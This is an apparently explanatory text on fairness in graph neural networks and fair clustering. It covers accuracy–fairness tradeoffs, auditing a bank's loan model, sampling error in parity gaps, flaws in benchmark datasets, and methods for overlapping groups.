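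The same question arises in clustering, where a model sorts people into clusters without labels, as when a bank divides its customers into segments. In *FairPGT*, Ghodsi, Seyedi and colleagues (2026) measured how much is lost by making clusters fair, and how this depends on the overlap between communities and groups. They generated networks of 2,000 people with four equal communities and two groups, and varied the overlap from 0, where group and community are unrelated, to 1, where each community belongs entirely to one group. Clusters are fair if each has the same mix of groups as the population. The parity gap is the largest deviation from that mix in any cluster.

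They measured quality by normalised mutual information (NMI), which is 1 if the clusters match the communities exactly and 0 if they are unrelated. If $Y$ is a person's community, $S$ their group and $C$ their cluster, it is

$$\text{NMI} = \frac{2\,I(C;Y)}{H(C) + H(Y)}$$

where $I$ is mutual information and $H$ is entropy, both in bits. Four equal communities give $H(Y) = 2$. Exactly fair clusters contain no information about the group, so they can't convey the part of the community information that the group also carries. This limits $I(C;Y)$ to $2 - I(Y;S)$. Since $H(C)$ is at least $I(C;Y)$,

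$$\text{NMI} \;\le\; \frac{2\,\big(2 - I(Y;S)\big)}{4 - I(Y;S)}$$

With no overlap, $I(Y;S)$ is 0 and the limit is 1, so fairness need not reduce accuracy. With full overlap, $I(Y;S)$ is 1 and the limit is 2/3, as Ghodsi and colleagues prove. Merging the communities in pairs, one from each group, produces fair clusters that reach this limit.

The paper's method, FairPGT, came close to that limit at full overlap, with an NMI of 0.65 and a parity gap of 0.2 points. Without fairness training, the same model found the communities almost perfectly but had a parity gap of 50 points. At an overlap of 0.75, FairPGT's NMI was only 0.57, although the formula gives a limit of about 0.87. The limit may not be attainable at that overlap, but a weakness in the method could also explain part of the shortfall.

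Real networks differed in the same way. Users of the music site LastFM form communities that overlap with the groups, and strengthening the fairness penalty until the gap was 3.5 points lowered the NMI from 0.36 to 0.29. On a network of basketball players, the gap fell from 10.3 to 1.7 points without a measurable loss. Both results need some caution, because the LastFM groups are artificial (the researchers derived them from users' favourite artists) and the basketball clusters were poor to begin with. They matched the players' salary classes with an NMI below 0.1, which left little quality to lose.

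Putting everyone in one cluster is perfectly fair but useless, like a classifier that predicts nearly the same thing for everyone. Ghodsi and colleagues therefore marked a run as collapsed if it used too few clusters or put more than 90% of people into one, and they excluded collapsed runs from their rankings on real networks. The same check would be easy to adopt for classifiers, but it doesn't catch every useless result. One competing method didn't collapse on LastFM and had a gap of only 2.9 points, but its NMI was 0.001.

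### When a gain on one measure is a loss on another

Reducing one fairness gap can widen another, even when both are measured on predictions. On the large version of Pokec-z, undersampling lowered the parity gap from 6.3 to 4.4 points but raised the equal opportunity gap from 1.3 to 2.4. On the same dataset, FairSIN left the parity gap almost unchanged and raised the equal opportunity gap to 4.4 points.

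Improving fairness at one level can also worsen it at another. FairDrop is meant to make the graph less segregated, but on both versions of Pokec-z its predictions had a larger parity gap than those of the ordinary network. On Cora and Citeseer, FairNeigh produced more balanced neighbourhoods but a larger gap in predicted links.

Ghodsi and colleagues provide the most direct test, because they could switch fairness training on and off at two levels of the same model, FairPGT. This graph transformer updates each person's vector from many other people's vectors and learns how much attention to give each one. They measured the ratio of attention given to people from the other group to attention given to people from the same group, relative to what the group sizes alone would produce. A ratio of 1 means that the split in attention matches the group sizes.

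| Fairness training at full overlap | Attention ratio | Parity gap of the clusters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.29 | 50 points |
| Attention only | 0.82 | 50 points |
| Clusters only | 3.7 | close to 0 |

Training only for fair clusters made the model favour people from the other group, so it still relied on group membership. Training only for neutral attention did not make the clusters fairer, because each person's own features, which reveal the group in these networks, reach the final layer without passing through attention. Training for both gave fair clusters and ratios between 0.84 and 1.01 at every degree of overlap.

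A competing method, sFairSC, had a similar problem. It makes the groups' average embeddings equal, and on LastFM a linear probe predicted group membership from the embeddings no better than chance. But the clusters built from them still had a parity gap of 37 points, because clustering depends on the whole distribution, not just the averages.

These conflicts were milder on real networks. On LastFM, training only for fair clusters did not push attention towards the other group. Leaving out the attention training changed the NMI and the parity gap by at most 0.013 on all the real networks tested.

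## Auditing a graph model and the errors that mislead an audit

A gap between groups in a model's decisions can come from the decision threshold, the trained model or the data. An auditor can separate these causes by starting with the decisions and working backwards.

### The order of an audit

Suppose an auditor examines a graph neural network that a bank uses to decide on loans.

| Step | Access needed | Question | What the result implies |
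|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | Decisions, groups, repayment records | Do outcomes differ between groups? | If the gap is larger than chance would produce, look at the scores |
| Scores | Each applicant's score | Does the gap depend on the threshold? | If it is small at other useful thresholds, change the threshold; if it is large at all of them, look at the model and data |
| Model without edges | Training data and code | Do the edges cause the gap? | If the gap disappears, look at the neighbourhoods; if it stays, look at the features and labels |
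| Embeddings | The learned vectors | Could other products that use these vectors discriminate? | If a probe finds the group, retrain the model or stop sharing the vectors |
| Neighbourhoods and graph | All edges, and the groups of applicants' contacts | Whose contacts reveal their group? | If own-group shares are high, reweight, add or drop edges for those people |

The repayment records used in the first step are incomplete, because a bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. To measure the equal opportunity gap, the auditor needs evidence about rejected applicants, such as how they repaid other lenders. The auditor should also check whether the bank approves nearly everyone, because that would make every gap small.

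The third step can show that the edges are not the cause of a gap. In network 2, the only feature is the group, so a model without edges has a parity gap of 1 at a cut-off of 0. One round of averaging over neighbours lowers the gap to 0.5, so the gap comes from the feature. This comparison is informative only if both models use the same tuning and stopping rule, since the choice of architecture alone can change a gap by several points.

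The embedding step matters even if the loan decisions are fair, and it needs a strong probe. The last step is often the hardest, because many of an applicant's contacts may not be customers and the bank may not know which groups they belong to.

### How large a gap chance can produce

Even a perfectly fair model will show some gap in a finite sample. If the model selects a share $r$ of each group and the test data has $n_A$ and $n_B$ people, the standard error of the parity gap is

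$$SE = \sqrt{r(1-r)\left(\frac{1}{n_A}+\frac{1}{n_B}\right)}$$

With 100 people per group and a selection rate of one half, the standard error ($SE$) of the gap is 7.1 percentage points. Since papers report the gap without its sign, chance errors in opposite directions do not cancel. A fair model will therefore show an average absolute gap of $SE\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or 5.6 points, and one test in 20 will show a gap of 14 points or more. Reducing the standard error to one point would require 5,000 people per group.

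The equal opportunity gap is noisier because it uses only people with a positive label. If half of each group has a positive label, the gap's standard error is 10 points when the true positive rate is one half. Adding groups also raises the expected gap. With seven groups of 100 people, the highest selection rate exceeds the lowest by 13.5 points on average, even if the model treats all groups alike.

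The next table applies the formula to four common data sets. It assumes that the test set contains half of the people in NBA, as in Dai and Wang's original split, and a quarter of the people in each of the others. The selection rate is one half for NBA and the share of positive labels for the others. The group shares for NBA and Pokec-z come from *Geometrical fairness in graph neural networks* (2026).

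| Data | Test people in each group | Standard error of the parity gap | Average absolute gap of a fair model |
|---|---|---|---|
| NBA, by nationality | 148 and 54 | 7.9 | 6.3 |
| German credit, by gender | 172 and 78 | 6.3 | 5.0 |
| Pokec-z, small version, by region | 1,212 and 703 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| Credit, by age | 6,829 and 671 | 1.7 | 1.3 |

On the Credit data, the standard error is still almost two points with 7,500 people in the test set, because only 9% of them belong to the smaller group.

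NBA, a network of basketball players, has only 403 nodes, and published differences between methods on it are mostly smaller than this noise. *Addressing Shortcomings in Fair Graph Learning Datasets* (Qian, Mao and colleagues, 2024) reports parity gaps of 4.0 points for a neural network without edges, 2.0 for a graph convolutional network, 1.9 for FairGNN and 6.2 for NIFTY. A perfectly fair model would have an average gap of about 6.3 points from noise alone, so none of these results is evidence of unfairness or proof of fairness.

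The margins printed beside such results can make them look more precise than they are. The four gaps have standard deviations of 0.9 to 1.9 points over five runs, whereas a fair model tested on fresh samples of this size would vary by about 4.8 points. The five runs probably used the same test players and differed only in the random start of training. If so, the margins measure variation in training, not how much the result depends on who was in the test set. *FairSample* (2024) describes a better design, with five random splits into training, validation and test data. This still understates the uncertainty for NBA, because test sets drawn from the same 403 players overlap.

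Comparing two models on the same people is more precise than testing each on a separate sample, because much of the sampling error cancels. Suppose the models disagree about 10% of the people in each group of 100. The standard error of the change in the signed gap is then about 4.5 points, compared with 10 points for separate samples. An auditor checking whether a fairness method worked should therefore compare decisions person by person.

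Which version of a model is kept from training can matter as much as sampling error. For FairGNN on NBA, Qian and colleagues found a parity gap of 7.0 points in the version with the lowest validation loss and 1.4 points in the version chosen by their own rule, which picks the fairest version among those with nearly the best accuracy. The version with the highest validation AUC had no gap because it made the same prediction for every player. Its test AUC was 0.80, the highest of all, so its scores ranked the players well and only its threshold was useless. An audit that measured only the gap would suggest a perfect result and miss this problem, which checking the scores would reveal.

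### Why connected people make the uncertainty harder to estimate

The formula assumes that decisions about different people are independent. Message passing violates this assumption because neighbours' scores are computed from much of the same data. If an error in one person's record raises the scores of ten friends and all ten are approved, those approvals partly reflect the same error, so they provide less evidence than ten independent decisions would.

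When people form separate clusters of size $m$ and decisions within a cluster have correlation $\rho$, the variance of a group's selection rate is multiplied by $1+(m-1)\rho$. With clusters of ten and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8. If each cluster lies within one group, the standard error of the gap in selection rates between two groups of 100 rises from 7.1 to 11.8 percentage points, and a fair model has an average absolute gap of 9.4 points.

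Real networks rarely consist of separate clusters, so an auditor cannot just look up the right factor. Edges between groups can also cause an error to raise approvals in both groups together. The error then partly cancels out in the gap between them, and the simple formula may overstate the uncertainty. An ordinary bootstrap, which resamples people one at a time, ignores these connections. Resampling whole communities accounts for more of them but works well only if there are many communities with few edges between them.

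Sampling error doesn't matter if the auditor only wants to know whether the bank treated last year's applicants equally and has the decisions on all of them, because the gap is then measured on everyone in question. It arises when the auditor wants to know how the model would treat other applicants.

### Flaws in the usual test data

German, Recidivism (also called Bail) and Credit began as tabular datasets. Researchers turned them into networks by linking people with similar records, so the edges mostly repeat information in the features. To test whether such edges help, Qian and colleagues compared graph models with a neural network that ignores them. The table shows accuracy and the parity gap in percentage points.

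| Data | No edges | Graph convolutional network | FairGNN | NIFTY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 71.4%, gap 7.3 | 71.5%, gap 36.7 | 69.8%, gap 1.8 | 70.4%, gap 4.8 |
| Recidivism | 88.1%, gap 0.8 | 84.5%, gap 7.4 | 84.5%, gap 7.3 | 77.7%, gap 5.0 |
| Credit | 76.9%, gap 2.3 | 73.6%, gap 11.5 | 73.4%, gap 4.4 | 73.5%, gap 8.6 |
| Pokec-z | 65.2%, gap 2.8 | 69.4%, gap 4.8 | 66.0%, gap 2.4 | 64.5%, gap 3.5 |
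| Pokec-n | 67.4%, gap 6.6 | 70.2%, gap 7.8 | 65.7%, gap 5.8 | 65.6%, gap 5.7 |
| NBA | 67.3%, gap 4.0 | 72.0%, gap 2.0 | 70.3%, gap 1.9 | 62.4%, gap 6.2 |

On the Recidivism and Credit datasets, ignoring the edges gave better accuracy and a smaller gap than either fairness method. A lender could avoid the damage done by artificial edges by not adding them, and would then not need a method to repair it.

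Qian and colleagues overstate two of their findings. On German, FairGNN and NIFTY had smaller gaps than the network without edges, which contradicts the claim that this network beat both methods on every measure on the three converted tables. FairGNN's smaller gap may be a by-product of approving almost everyone, since its accuracy of 69.8% and F1 score of 82.1% are close to the 70% and 82.4% that approving everyone would give. On Pokec and NBA, the edges raised the ordinary model's accuracy by three to five points, which contradicts the conclusion that the edges in all six data sets lack useful information. The results do show that FairGNN and NIFTY lost most or all of this gain on Pokec.

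Loveland and Koutra report that the common versions of Pokec contain labels and sensitive attributes for only about 1% of people, with no way to recover the rest. Nobody can calculate a person's own-group share without knowing which groups that person's contacts belong to.

Versions of a dataset also differ in size. Qian and colleagues list 67,797 nodes and 69 features for Pokec-z, while the version in *Geometrical fairness in graph neural networks* has 7,659 nodes and 278 features. Purificato and colleagues used a Pokec network of 13,504 people with age as the sensitive attribute. Results on datasets with the same name can therefore differ widely. An ordinary graph convolutional network on Pokec-n had a parity gap of 7.8 points in Qian and colleagues' test, 2.8 in the *Grad2Fair* paper and 1.4 in *Towards Fair Graph Neural Networks via Graph Counterfactual without Sensitive Attributes* (2024).

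Other studies have no real sensitive attribute and instead use a paper's topic or a node's number of connections. Loveland and Koutra argue that a sensitive attribute should be a trait that has led to unequal treatment of people, and that using the number of connections confuses discrimination with a model's general difficulty with sparse data. That difficulty can still harm people with few contacts, such as recent immigrants, but a study should measure it separately.

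### Replacement data sets

Qian and colleagues offer seven replacements. Two are fully synthetic, and three are the converted tables with altered edges. For German, they removed 4,000 edges between people of the same gender with different labels and added 2,500 edges between people of the same gender with the same label. A graph convolutional network's accuracy rose from 71.5% to 82.1%. The changes made the edges useful by encoding the true labels in them. Such data can test whether a method exploits a known signal while limiting a known bias, but the accuracy figures don't indicate how well the method would predict real repayment.

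The other two replacement datasets come from Twitter and have real follow relationships. Sport contains 3,508 basketball and baseball players, and the task is to predict a player's sport, with race as the sensitive attribute. In one racial group 92% of players have the positive label, compared with 7% in the other, so parity is a poor goal because even a perfect classifier has a parity gap of 86 points. Occupation is more useful. It contains 6,951 people in computer science or psychology, with gender as the sensitive attribute. Using the edges raised accuracy from 78.6% to 81.7% but widened the parity gap from 21.4 to 25.2 points, so a fairness method has something to correct. Base rates still differ by about 34 points, so equal opportunity is the better criterion here too.

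Loveland and Koutra's three data sets have labels and sensitive attributes for everyone. Their version of Pokec has 69,949 people and leaves out free-text features, because earlier papers had processed these in different ways. It has only about 130,000 edges, an average of fewer than four contacts per person, so it is a weak test of methods that rebalance neighbourhoods. The Toloka data is a better test of these methods, with 519,000 edges among 11,758 workers, and its labels record whether workers were banned, a decision that affects them.

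### Estimating missing group labels

An auditor who doesn't know applicants' groups can estimate them, as FairGNN does during training. If mistakes in the estimate are unrelated to the decisions within each true group, the auditor can correct the measured gap between groups for those mistakes. For example, if 80% of the people assigned to each group belong to it, the auditor divides the gap by 0.6, as the earlier calculation for FairGNN implies.

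This correction can fail badly if the auditor estimates people's groups from their contacts. Suppose each group has 100 applicants, 80 with contacts mostly in their own group and 20 with contacts mostly in the other. A graph model approves 60% of the people whose contacts are mostly in A and 40% of the rest. The true approval rates are then 56% in group A and 44% in group B, a gap of 12 points. If the auditor assigns each person to the group most of their contacts belong to, the estimate is again 80% correct, but the measured gap is 20 points, and dividing by 0.6 raises it to 33. It is safer to ask a random sample of applicants for their group and measure the gap directly. With 1,000 answers per group, the standard error is at most 2.2 points, though the result may be biased if people who decline to answer differ much from those who do.

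### Training without group labels

Some methods try to train a fair model without knowing or estimating anyone's group. In *Grad2Fair* (July 2026), Zhu and colleagues start from the idea that a model makes different kinds of mistakes for different groups. Their method looks for these differences in the gradient, which measures how strongly a person's loss responds to small changes in their features:

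1. A first model trains normally for 50 or 100 passes, then trains only on the people about whom it is most confident. This is meant to exaggerate its reliance on shortcuts that work for the majority.
2. For each person $u$ whom this model classifies wrongly, the method computes the length of the gradient and rescales it to a value $\tilde k_u$ between 0 and 1.
3. A new model trains on everyone, with weight $w_u = 1 + \lambda \tilde k_u$ for the people misclassified in step 2 and weight 1 for the rest.

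With $\lambda = 10$, the misclassified person with the largest gradient counts 11 times as much as someone whom the first model classified correctly.

On Credit, the method lowered the parity gap of a graph convolutional network from 11.9 to 4.7 points, while accuracy rose from 73.8% to 75.0%. Three competing methods left gaps of at least 10.5 points. But approving a random 60% of people and keeping the ordinary model's decisions for the rest would give about the same gap with an accuracy of 76.3%, so the Credit result doesn't show that the method is useful. The gap also had a standard deviation of 4.6 points between runs. On Pokec-n, the gap fell from 2.8 to 0.9 points and accuracy from 68.6% to 67.2%. This result is more convincing, although the gap was small to begin with.

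The explanation for these results is uncertain. Zhu and colleagues reported the Credit and Pokec-n results without the first model's extra training on confident cases, because the method worked better without it. Their proofs assume that confident cases come mostly from the majority and that reweighting favours the minority, which is most of what they set out to show. A larger $\lambda$ improved fairness but lowered accuracy, so a lender would still need some group labels to choose its value.

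The paper also proposes GradDist, a measure of bias that needs no group labels. It is the distance between the two highest peaks in the distribution of misclassified people's gradients, divided by the range of all the gradients. In three series of synthetic networks, it correlated at 0.87 to 0.90 with the amount of bias the researchers had built in. But on Pokec-z, the two groups' gradients overlapped completely even though the ordinary model had a parity gap of 8.2 points. The peaks could also separate people by something other than the sensitive attribute. GradDist therefore can't replace group labels in an audit.

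Other methods of this kind have had little success on Pokec. In *Towards Fair Graph Neural Networks via Graph Counterfactual without Sensitive Attributes*, four earlier methods lowered the gap on Pokec-z from 8.1 points to between 7.6 and 8.0. All four raised it on Pokec-n, from 1.4 points to between 2.4 and 2.8.

### Groups that overlap

A model can treat women and men equally, and people from two regions equally, and still treat some combinations very differently. Suppose that 400 people apply for a loan, 100 from each combination of sex and region, and that the bank approves the following shares:

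| | North | South | Both regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Men | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| Both sexes | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The parity gap is 0 by sex and 0 by region, but 40 points between combinations of sex and region. An auditor who tests one attribute at a time would miss the 40-point gap.

Testing every combination of attributes can make the groups so small that sampling error alone produces large gaps. If the true approval rate were 60% for everyone, the highest and lowest rates among four groups of 100 would differ by about 10 points on average, so a gap of 40 points is clear evidence of a real difference. With five yes-or-no attributes, the same 400 applicants would fall into 32 groups of 12 or 13 people, and the average gap would be more than 50 points even if the model were fair. Auditors should therefore choose in advance the combinations that raise legal or historical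 concerns. They can treat large gaps in other combinations as leads to check on new applicants.

Pal (2026), in *A Boolean Function-Theoretic Framework for Expressivity in GNNs*, proposes a training method for such groups called FairSBF. The user describes a group by a logical formula, and the method adds a penalty for every part of the formula:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{fair}} = \sum_{g} \left| \frac{1}{|S_g|}\sum_{v \in S_g} \hat y_v - \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v \in V} \hat y_v \right|$$

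Here $S_g$ is the set of people who satisfy part $g$, $V$ is the set of all people, and $\hat y_v$ is the model's score for person $v$. If the scores in the loan example equal the approval rates, the parts "woman" and "from the north" add nothing to the penalty. The part "either a woman or from the north, but not both" adds 20 points, because it selects the two combinations with a 40% approval rate. The method can correct the problem only if someone includes that part.

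Pal tested FairSBF on Pokec-z with a formula based on gender, region and age, and reports higher accuracy and smaller gaps than for competing methods. The comparison is weak because the competitors trained with simpler group definitions. The formula is also easier than it looks, because no one can meet both of its conditions. It joins them by "either, but not both", which Pal's theory identifies as a difficult operation, but an ordinary "or" would select the same people. The formula covers six of the eight combinations of gender, region and age.

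Pal also argues that adversarial training, edge masking and biased random walks can't enforce fairness for combinations of three or more attributes. This is true only if each method receives the attributes separately. A developer can instead treat each of the eight combinations as a group and use a method that accepts several groups, such as FairProp, as long as every combination has enough people.
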